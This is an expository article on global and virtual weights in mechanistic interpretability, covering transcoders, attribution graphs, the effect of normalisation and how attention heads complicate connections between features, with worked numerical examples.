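# Global weights in interpretability: when a connection between two network components holds across inputs

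## Features, virtual weights and per-prompt graphs

A global weight is a number meant to describe how one component of a neural network affects another on every input. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the goal as reading a network much as one reads a program, without reference to any particular context. A network's parameters stay the same whatever the input, but in a language model they do not directly link the components that people find interpretable. Researchers have to calculate those links, and how far to trust the results is an open question.

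### Inside a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

The usual picture of what happens between two components comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector. What a layer writes stays in the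 stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Many neurons also share the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to it.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information from one token position to another. Each head computes an attention pattern, which depends on the text and sets how much each position takes from each earlier one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

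### From neurons to features

Most neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that each stands for more than one thing, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, and some neurons in vision models fire on unrelated clusters such as "poetry" and "dice".

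The leading explanation for why some neurons respond to several concepts is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts are present at once. But with more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several.

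Dictionary learning is the standard way around this. Researchers train a second, much wider network on the original network's activations, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given token. A unit or direction found this way is called a feature. It is active on few inputs and often has a meaning that a person can describe. The best-known tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activation vector it is given. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces the layer's output, so its features represent a step of computation and not just a state.

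In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), each feature has two vectors. The transcoder reads the layer's input x by taking its dot product with one of them, the encoder vector, then adding a constant b and setting the result to zero if it is negative.

activation = max(0, encoder · x + b)

Each active feature writes its decoder vector multiplied by its activation. The transcoder sums these contributions and adds a constant vector to estimate the MLP's output. Training minimises the squared distance between this estimate and the true output, plus a penalty on the total activation. In one transcoder for GPT2-small, a feature's encoder vector most closely matched the embeddings of "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, the researchers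 judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. The sample was small and the measure subjective, but the transcoders' extra usefulness did not obviously come with less interpretable features.

The case against neurons has since weakened a little. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their features are near copies of single neurons, with the encoder and decoder both closely aligned to the same neuron. These copies are a small part of most dictionaries, but in late layers they typically account for about half or more of all feature activations. A neuron's strongest activations scored about as well for interpretability as those of transcoder features, but its weaker activations did not. Neurons are therefore polysemantic, but how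 polysemantic they appear depends partly on how much of their activation range one examines. The features that matched no neuron varied more between training runs, which is a reason for caution about treating every feature as a part of the original model.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built the framework used in most of the recent debate about global weights. They used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, so it has one encoder vector and a decoder vector for each of those layers.

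The CLT is designed this way because models often seem to boost the same information repeatedly as it moves up the layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1, which is much easier to read. But if the original model really does run a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, the CLT hides it.

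Replacing all the MLP neurons with CLT features, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT (10 million features) gave a replacement model whose most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. Even so, small errors at each layer compound, and a model whose top prediction differs half the time is still a rough stand-in.

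To study one prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators it uses to normalise the residual stream, and the gap between each MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction of it. They then freeze the patterns and denominators and add the gaps back in as constants. By construction, the result matches the original exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only there, because the gaps are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts from it further away. The two models can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the models respond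 alike when perturbed.

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computes its output on a prompt. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from one feature to another gives the direct effect of the source on the target, which is the source's activation times a coefficient. The local replacement model freezes attention and normalisation and replaces the MLPs with transcoders, so everything between two features is linear and these effects add up to the target's input before its threshold. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

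### Two questions about one connection

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The attribution graph shows several parallel paths. In the path for the last digit, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths track the approximate size of the answer and feed features that include one for sums near 92. The features for "ends in 5" and "about 92" together determine the answer, 95.

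The graph for 36+59 explains why the model gave its answer on that prompt, but not how the "6 + 9" feature affects the "ends in 5" feature in general. It does not show whether the connection has the same effect on 46+29 or in a table of figures with no plus sign, or what else drives the "ends in 5" feature. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights of the replacement model and found that features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features, and so on. A "7 + 8" feature is inactive on 36+59, so the graph for that prompt, which by default includes only active features, omits it.

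Averaging many single-prompt results does not fully solve this problem. Dunefsky and colleagues object that an average over inputs loses information about how much a connection matters on a particular input. They wanted a description that cleanly separates input-dependent and input-independent parts.

In an ordinary multilayer perceptron, where each layer feeds directly into the next, the influence of one neuron on another in the next layer is the weight between them. This weight is an entry in a matrix and is the same for every input. For neurons further apart, one follows the weights through the layers between them.

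Features come from dictionary learning, so a transformer's parameters include no weight for any pair of them. Two features interact indirectly: one writes to the residual stream and the other reads from it, perhaps many layers later, along with everything else that has accumulated there. If the route passes through an original MLP layer, the effect depends on which neurons are in the sensitive part of their range. Dunefsky and colleagues make this precise for features from sparse autoencoders. The usual estimate of influence multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the derivative of the later feature with respect to it, and with an MLP in between, that derivative changes from input to input. Transcoders remove this obstacle by replacing the MLP, but they don't address attention, whose patterns the model computes afresh for each text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the interaction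 between two features as having a context-independent component and a context-dependent one, and would like global weights that capture both.

### How virtual weights came to join features

The context-independent component predates transcoders. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced "virtual weights", the implicit connections between any two layers. Because the residual stream is linear, multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives these weights. At that stage, virtual weights connected whole layers, and the models studied had at most two layers, all attention. The researchers acknowledged that their approach had made much less progress with MLPs.

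Two papers in 2024 extended the idea to single features and to connections through the MLP. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, showed that the coefficient between an upstream feature and a transcoder feature stays constant across inputs, and called this "edge invariance". They concluded that if the main contributor to a downstream feature becomes active on a new input, one can largely expect the downstream feature to activate again, unless other features now counteract it. The algebra guarantees only the constant coefficient. Whether the expectation holds depends on which other features are active and on whether the two ever occur together. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the same kind of fixed term and claimed more cautiously that it provides information about the model's general behaviour. *Circuit Insights*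 (2025) takes their results on GPT-2 as a sign that transcoders can support both prompt-specific graphs and global maps of connections.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the calculation to CLT features in 2025 and called the resulting virtual weights a simple form of global weight. Confusingly, they also use "virtual weight", with "virtual" in brackets, for the coefficient on an edge of an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this second meaning and defines the coefficient as a local derivative on a fixed prompt. Such a coefficient can include whatever the attention heads carried on that prompt, and it changes with the prompt. Only a coefficient that depends solely on the parameters is a candidate for a global weight.

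The stated aim of all this work is to find circuits that hold across inputs, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as an object with "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They admit that their own work falls short of this, since an attribution graph is valid only locally, for a single prompt. They had some success with global weights in arithmetic and in a study of refusals, where features for harmful requests took their input from features for many specific kinds of harm, but they mostly found the global connections hard to understand. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the main motive for studying attribution graphs was to avoid interference weights, the connections that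 superposition creates between features and that do nothing useful for the model.

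## Which part of a connection is the same on every input

Ameisen and colleagues describe three kinds of path by which one feature in a cross-layer transcoder can influence another. On a residual-direct path, the source feature writes to the residual stream, and the target feature reads that output directly at a later layer and the same token position. On an attention-direct path, attention heads carry a transformed copy of the source's output to the target, often at a different token position. On an indirect path, the source activates other features, which then act on the target.

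Only the residual-direct path's coefficient can be calculated from the parameters alone. An attention-direct path also runs through fixed matrices, but the attention pattern, which depends on the text, scales the result.

Indirect paths have no constant coefficient because every feature along the way has a threshold. Suppose a source feeds a middle feature with coefficient 1, and the middle feature feeds the target with coefficient 2. The middle feature's activation is its input minus 1, or zero if that is negative. A source activation of 2 gives the middle feature an activation of 1, which adds 2 to the target, or 1 per unit of source activation. A source activation of 0.5 leaves the middle feature at zero and adds nothing. The effect per unit would change again if another feature also fed the middle one. Ge and colleagues say the same of their graphs, in which each edge is linear but an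 effect over several edges may not be, because an inactive feature passes nothing on.

### The coefficient on the direct path

Dunefsky and colleagues derive the constant term for ordinary transcoders, which have one decoder vector per feature. They assume the target is active, which lets them ignore the cut-off at zero, and they leave out the encoder's constant because it does not depend on the source. This leaves the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream.

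The stream is a sum, and a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the target's input splits into one term for the token embedding and one for each earlier layer. Leaving normalisation aside, this is exact. Next comes an approximation: Dunefsky and colleagues replace the output of an earlier MLP layer with the transcoder's estimate of it. That estimate is itself a sum over features, so the MLP layer's term splits again, into one term for each feature:

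contribution = source activation × (source decoder · target encoder)

They call the first factor, which the prompt determines, "input-dependent" and the second, which training fixes, "input-invariant". The second can be calculated without running the model.

In a cross-layer transcoder the source has several decoder vectors, and the target can read only what the source has written by then. If the source is at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, the decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 count. Those for layer 6 and above don't, because the target reads the stream before the layer 6 output goes in. Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors that count and take the dot product with the target's encoder vector:

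V = (sum of the source's decoder vectors written before the target reads) · target encoder

contribution = source activation × V

This V is the virtual weight. Suppose a model's residual stream has only two dimensions. The source writes (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 1) at the next, and the target's encoder vector is (0.6, 0.2). These decoder vectors add up to (1.5, 1), so V = 1.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.1. On three prompts where the source's activation is 2, 0.5 and 0, it contributes 2.2, 0.55 and 0 to the target's input. The contribution changes from prompt to prompt, but the coefficient is always 1.1, even when the source is inactive. A target with the same encoder vector one layer earlier would read only the first write, so its virtual weight would be 0.6.

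The same operation works for anything that writes to the stream and anything that reads from it. Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. It turns a token into its embedding and the embedding directly into logits, so the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices is a table with one fixed score for every pair of tokens. Such a model can at best learn how often each token follows each other token. In a larger model, the table is one term among many, and it often seems to hold pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding. This gave them the list of Polish surname endings without looking at any text.

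Virtual weights also don't depend on the choice of basis for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream's individual dimensions have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. This rotation would change the entries of the encoder and decoder vectors but not their dot products.

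### Why an average over prompts is not a substitute

A researcher who wants a general description could instead average the effect over many prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the difficulty of generalizing from one prompt. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that this feature, located before an MLP layer, is important for activating some feature after it. The experiment does not show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is active on some texts where the later feature is not.

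More prompts help only to the extent that they are well chosen. In the invented example, the average contribution over the three prompts is about 0.92. It would be 1.65 over three prompts with source activations of 2, 2 and 0.5, and zero over any set of prompts where the source is inactive. V is 1.1 in every case, but a researcher who knew only these averages might conclude that there were three connections of different strengths, or that in one setting there was no connection.

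With the virtual weights, one can look up the direct connection from the English surname feature without needing a text that contains an English surname. They help less with the other question, about texts where the source is active and the target is not, because the answer depends on the target's other inputs at the time. An average measures how often and how strongly a connection is used on a given kind of text, which the virtual weights cannot do, and Ameisen and colleagues eventually combine the two.

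### Normalisation changes the scale

The derivation so far has left out normalisation, which transformers apply to the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, another common method, does the same without subtracting the mean. The subtraction, the weights and the constants are the same linear operation on every input, so one can fold them into the neighbouring matrices. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the division is the exception, because the model must compute the standard deviation separately for each vector.

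With normalisation, the contribution is the source's activation times V, divided by a number that varies with the context. If that number is 2 on the first prompt of the invented example and 4 on the second, the contributions of 2.2 and 0.55 become 1.1 and 0.1375. One unit of source activation then contributes 0.55 on the first prompt and 0.275 on the second.

Elhage and colleagues knew about this but set it aside because, "up to a variable scaling", the operation merges into the adjacent weights. They also expected that batch normalisation could replace it. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it merges into the weights completely. Baroni and colleagues report that batch normalisation performs worse in language models, so the variable scaling has stayed.

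In GPT-2 models, the residual stream vector at the first token is close to ten times as long as the vectors at other positions. Baroni and colleagues traced most of this growth in GPT-2 Medium to attention at layer 3, where the length rises from about 500 to 3,600. Other things being equal, a feature with a given activation contributes roughly a tenth as much to its targets at the first token as at later positions.

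The denominator is always positive, so dividing by it never makes a connection with a positive V negative. All the sources feeding a target at a given token are also divided by the same number, so their shares of the target's input stay the same. Normalisation therefore makes V unreliable for comparing a connection's strength between two contexts, but it causes much less trouble for ranking the influences on a target within one context.

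The denominator is a harder problem because it depends on everything in the stream, including the source's own output. A feature can therefore affect a target even when the virtual weight between them is zero, by making the vector longer. According to Baroni and colleagues, almost every component affects almost every later one in this way. The standard remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues freeze it at the value recorded on the prompt, and Dunefsky and colleagues estimate a scaling constant from the lengths of the vector before and after normalisation.

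Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the denominator. In GPT-2 Small, they removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the logit for the correct next token. They then compared this change with the estimate obtained by keeping the original denominator. Over 1,000 sequences, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The figure measures attention heads acting on logits, so it does not carry over directly to pairs of features, whose individual writes are presumably smaller. But the error is large, and freezing the denominator is the same approximation in both cases.

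Some neurons, called confidence neurons, act almost entirely through the denominator. They are in the last MLP layer, have large output weights, and push all the logits up or down by about the same amount. An equal change to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the direct coefficients miss these neurons' effect. The neurons work by changing the length of the vector, and with it the denominator, which spreads the logits out or draws them together. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the model's predictions got worse. The same replacement had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

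### Transformers without normalisation

That version of GPT-2 comes close to a setting where the constant coefficient is exact. Baroni and colleagues built it by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation block at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement so it could adjust. Replacing all the blocks at once damaged the model irreparably. The gradual method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text, the resulting models' loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size.

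Repeating the comparison of attention heads on GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm reduced the error from 49% to zero. This was guaranteed because the operation is linear without LayerNorm, which makes the two ways of calculating the effect mathematically the same. In such a model, a transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later feature's input would be the earlier feature's activation times a number that is the same on every input.

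However, the models don't behave exactly like the original GPT-2 models. Their predictions are more confident. The entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it did very badly on a handful of sequences. Its median loss was only slightly higher than the original's. Further training did not close the small gap in performance. Baroni and colleagues say that the models' internals are similar to the originals' but not the same, and advise caution in using one to study the other. They tried the method only on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019.

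Other ways of avoiding normalisation also have drawbacks. Nabeshima trained toy language models from scratch without it in 2024, but Baroni and colleagues doubt that this would work for large ones. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a fixed S-shaped function, but because that function is not linear, it doesn't allow an exact constant coefficient either.

Removing normalisation helped less than many had expected with estimating effects that run through the whole network. Attribution patching quickly estimates what would happen if one copied an activation from one prompt into another, by assuming that the network responds in proportion to the change. Its errors are large in the residual stream, and LayerNorm was a leading suspected cause. On 480 prompts, however, Baroni and colleagues found that the estimates for GPT-2 Small were no better without LayerNorm than with it. They conclude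 that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause the errors. For virtual weights, this means that one can make the direct path exactly linear, but a change to a feature also spreads through attention and the MLP layers, which remain nonlinear.

### Thresholds come between input and activation

Even without normalisation, V, like an edge in an attribution graph, describes the source's contribution to the target's input, not to the target's activation. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged if it is above a threshold and returns zero otherwise. If the target in the invented example has a threshold of 1, nothing else feeds it, and we ignore normalisation, then contributions of 2.2, 0.55 and 0 produce activations of 2.2, 0 and 0, because 0.55 is below the threshold.

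Other inputs to the target can change the outcome in either direction. If another feature contributes −1.5 on the first prompt, the total is 0.7 and the target stays inactive, even though the source still contributes 2.2. If another feature contributes 0.6 on the second prompt, the total is 1.15 and the target becomes active. Without the source, the total would have been 0.6 and the target's activation zero, so the source's contribution of 0.55 raises that activation by 1.15. The contribution is always the source's activation times V, but its effect on the target's activation can be zero or larger than the contribution itself.

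This is why Dunefsky and colleagues assume an active target, and why Ge and colleagues state their "edge invariance" for a downstream feature that is already active. The assumption is reasonable for explaining why a feature was active on a prompt. It is harder to justify for a global claim, which should also cover inputs where the target is inactive, perhaps because the source suppressed it.

The linearity of the input also limits what direct connections can compute, as Ameisen and colleagues show with addition. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers of a sum separately and is active on both 1+4 and 2+3. Its combined input on those two sums equals its combined input on 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four numbers are involved. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, the other two cannot both be below it. A feature meant to detect sums of 5 would therefore also be active on a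 sum of 4 or 6. To detect only 5, the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits, like the "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So even exact direct weights from the number features to a sum feature can't fully explain how the model adds.

Some transcoders have no fixed threshold. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how image models recognise abstract concepts such as "angry" from concrete signs such as fire. Their transcoders have 49,152 features in each layer, and on any input they keep the 1,024 with the largest values and set the rest to zero. A feature with an input of 1.7 is kept if the 1,024th largest value is 1.5, but set to zero if it is 1.9. Features with no connection to the target feature can therefore set it to zero just by having larger values.

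Ding and colleagues derive the same factorisation as Dunefsky and colleagues, on the condition that the target is among the features selected on the input under study. Once the set of selected features is fixed, each one's activation equals its input, so the relation is linear again. The virtual weight is still constant, but the target's activation now depends on every other feature in the layer as well as on its own input.

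### What a constant coefficient leaves open

The formula for V gives a number for any two features at different layers, and a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features has tens of trillions of such pairs. Because the calculation uses no text, it can't show whether the source and the target are ever active on the same token. If they never are, a coefficient of 1.1 between them contributes nothing to the target's activation. Ge and colleagues had constant coefficients for the direct edges into their transcoder features, but still listed as a limitation that their analysis was specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

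The size of V also doesn't establish how much a connection matters, partly because its units are arbitrary. In a transcoder that sets negative values to zero, one can double a feature's decoder vectors and halve its encoder vector and constant. This halves the feature's activations and doubles all its outgoing virtual weights, but its contributions to everything downstream stay the same. Rules such as the one Ge and colleagues use, which caps the length of decoder vectors at 1 during training, make the weights easier to compare, but the weights still don't measure importance. Even a large contribution may not matter, because its target may be far below its threshold or may barely affect the model's output.

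The derivation also approximates the MLP layer with a transcoder. V is constant because the transcoder's parameters are constant, but a different transcoder trained on the same layer has different parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that match no single neuron differ between training runs, and where features differ, the virtual weights between them differ too. The original model has MLP neurons instead of these features, so only an experiment on that model can show whether it responds to a change in the source as V predicts.

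## Connections through attention, whose strength depends on the context

The virtual weight V covers only the residual-direct path. Attention-direct paths also have fixed coefficients, but each head scales them by an amount that depends on the text. A head can carry a feature's output back into the same token position, where it adds to the direct path's effect.

### What a head moves and where it looks

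Elhage and colleagues split an attention head into two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head attends to. It multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at every position so far by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives an attention score. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

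The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head moves. The head multiplies the stream at each position by its OV matrix, scales the result by that position's attention weight, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The OV matrix is the same for every text, so the whole head is linear when the attention weights are frozen, as in an attribution graph.

Leaving normalisation aside, a feature's effect on a later feature through one head is:

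C = target encoder · (OV matrix × source decoder)

contribution = source activation × attention weight × C

C depends only on the parameters, so it is as global as V, but the attention weight varies with the context. Suppose the source writes (1, 0), the OV matrix turns this into (0, 2), and the target's encoder vector is (0.3, 0.6). Then C = 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. On one prompt, the source's activation is 2, its position has an attention score of 4, and two other positions have scores of 0. The attention weight on the source is about 0.96, and the contribution is about 2.3. A second prompt is the same except for one extra token with a score of 8. The source's activation, its score and C are unchanged, but the weight on the source falls to about 0.02 and the contribution to about 0.04.

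C still limits the head's effect on the target. Since attention weights lie between 0 and 1, a source with an activation of 2 and a C of 1.2 can add at most 2.4 to the target through this head, and cannot reduce it. With several heads, even the sign of the total effect can depend on the prompt. If a second head has a C of −0.8 for the same two features, the source excites the target on prompts where the first head attends to it and suppresses the target where the second one does. The direct path can also oppose the heads, and for a newline feature in one small trained model the two cancel.

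### Too many heads to list

Heads also act in chains, where one head moves a feature's output to a second position and another moves it to a third. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. So each chain has its own fixed coefficient for each pair of features.

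The number of chains grows quickly with their length. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Between its token embeddings and its logits, there are 9,504 chains of two heads and 380,160 chains of three. There are about 23 trillion chains of all lengths, because a chain can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer.

Most of these chains may not matter. Elhage and colleagues measured their effect in a two-layer model without MLPs. They ran the model several times with its original attention patterns, each time replacing the heads' outputs with those saved from the previous run. Each run therefore allowed chains one head longer than the last. Chains of two heads reduced the loss only slightly. The researchers suspected that such chains matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

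Ameisen and colleagues considered calculating a global weight for each individual head. They saw that these weights would leave out chains of heads, and would be of little use without an understanding of why each head attends where it does.

### What a graph with frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for this prompt, edges run from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the logit for "Sally". These edges show that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph could not have shown why a head attended to Sally rather than Bob. The graph is built with the attention pattern held fixed, so it has no edges for the effects features have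 by changing where a head attends.

Elhage and colleagues had already worked out how small models do this. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the previous one and copies information about it forward, so the position of "Sally" contains information about "Aunt". In the second layer, a head known as an induction head compares the current token with this copied information. At the second "Aunt", its query matches the key at "Sally", so it attends there, and its OV part raises the logit of "Sally". These heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't rely on which words tend to follow which.

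This minimal account is slightly too simple even for the two-layer model. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later reported that a software bug had caused an error in the diagram of how the model's heads feed into one another. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The OV coefficient from "Sally" to "say Sally" is equally large in a text that doesn't mention an aunt. The connection works on this prompt because "Aunt" matches the trace of "Aunt", but neither is an endpoint of the edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain this case, and that on many prompts this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, the graph links the letter B to the answer B but doesn't show how the model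 identified B as correct.

### Weights that need two features at once

Explaining where a head looks requires another kind of weight. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiply out the attention score. Apart from terms for constants and reconstruction errors, this gives one term for each pair of features:

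W = query-side feature's vector · (QK matrix × key-side feature's vector)

term = query-side activation × key-side activation × W

In the simplest transformers, W is fixed for each pair. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which change W according to the tokens' positions, so the score also depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Each term here is a product of two activations, while the contribution through V or C grows in proportion to one. Each head also has its own W for every pair of features. The LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* looks at QK and OV tables for one layer of Google's Gemma 2, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features, which gives more than 250 million pairs for each head. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "quadratic explosion".

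When the score is high, the head moves whatever its OV part can read at the attended position, not just the key-side feature that raised the score. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the trace of "Aunt" attracts the attention, but the head copies "Sally". Fully describing one connection through one head therefore takes four features: two that set the attention, a source, and a target.

### Can one read an attention layer from its weights?

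Elhage and colleagues claimed in 2021 that, in the smallest models, both parts can be read directly from the parameters. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, tokens take the place of features. The QK part becomes a table of scores for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV part becomes a table of how much each earlier token, if the head attends to it, changes the logit of every possible next token. Together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, which are patterns such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". On their account, the model is a table of which token follows which, plus several sets of skip-trigrams.

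With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the tables still revealed how the models behaved. By one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying tokens. The tables also account for some odd mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because where the head attends depends on "keep" and on "in" or "at", while its output depends only on "keep".

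The equivalence is false as a mathematical claim, though, and critics later gave a counterexample. Suppose the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. With skip-trigrams, each earlier letter gives a fixed push towards T or F, and the model adds the pushes up. ACQ and BDQ together contain the same letters as ADQ and BCQ, so the pushes have the same total for each pair and can't favour T on the first pair and F on the second.

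One attention layer with two heads can solve the task. At Q, the first head gives B a very large score, C and D scores of zero, and everything else a very negative score. If B is present, the head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and promotes T, or attends to D and promotes F. The second head handles the strings that begin with B. If A is present, it attends to A and writes nothing. Otherwise it promotes F for C and T for D. The first head's OV table has an entry linking C to T, but that entry has no effect on BCQ because the head attends only to B.

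This disproves the literal claim and means that a QK entry can't be interpreted by itself, because a score of zero is high or low only relative to the other scores in the same text. The critics also imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in code, attends to Python keywords and writes nothing. Nobody could discover this from the QK entries for the nouns.

The OV table is still correct, and so is the QK table as a table of scores. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that attention depends on all the tokens so far, but that once the attention weight is settled, the effect on the output depends only on the token the head attends to. In these simplified models, the two tables and the table for the direct path determine the output on any text, but one has to apply the softmax to that text to find the output. An informal investigation found that skip-trigrams are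 a fair but not excellent approximation of real one-layer language models.

A member of the 2021 team welcomed the critics' counterexample in a reply, describing it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared the QK table to a list of how strongly different proteins bind to a target. The list is accurate even though a strongly binding protein can block a weakly binding one, and anyone who knows which proteins are present can work out which will be blocked.

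More fundamentally, the critics doubted that anyone could understand a model without reference to its inputs. The reply accepted that researchers should use data, but argued that an explanation based on a narrow set of inputs may fail on others, which is a serious problem if the aim is to know whether a model is safe in unfamiliar situations. The same researcher had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He found a neat explanation, but it failed on the full range of training text, where the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things.

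I think both sides are right about different quantities, since computing C requires no data but finding the attention weight does. Thinking of one-layer attention in terms of skip-trigrams may also have misled later researchers. A commenter on *an ov coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, speculates that it led researchers to misunderstand a toy model.

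### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues applied their decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. They could then calculate how much each head contributed to each edge and which pairs of features produced that head's attention scores.

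On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward seem to combine two heuristics, one for finding any name and one for finding the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token from only the QK part of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

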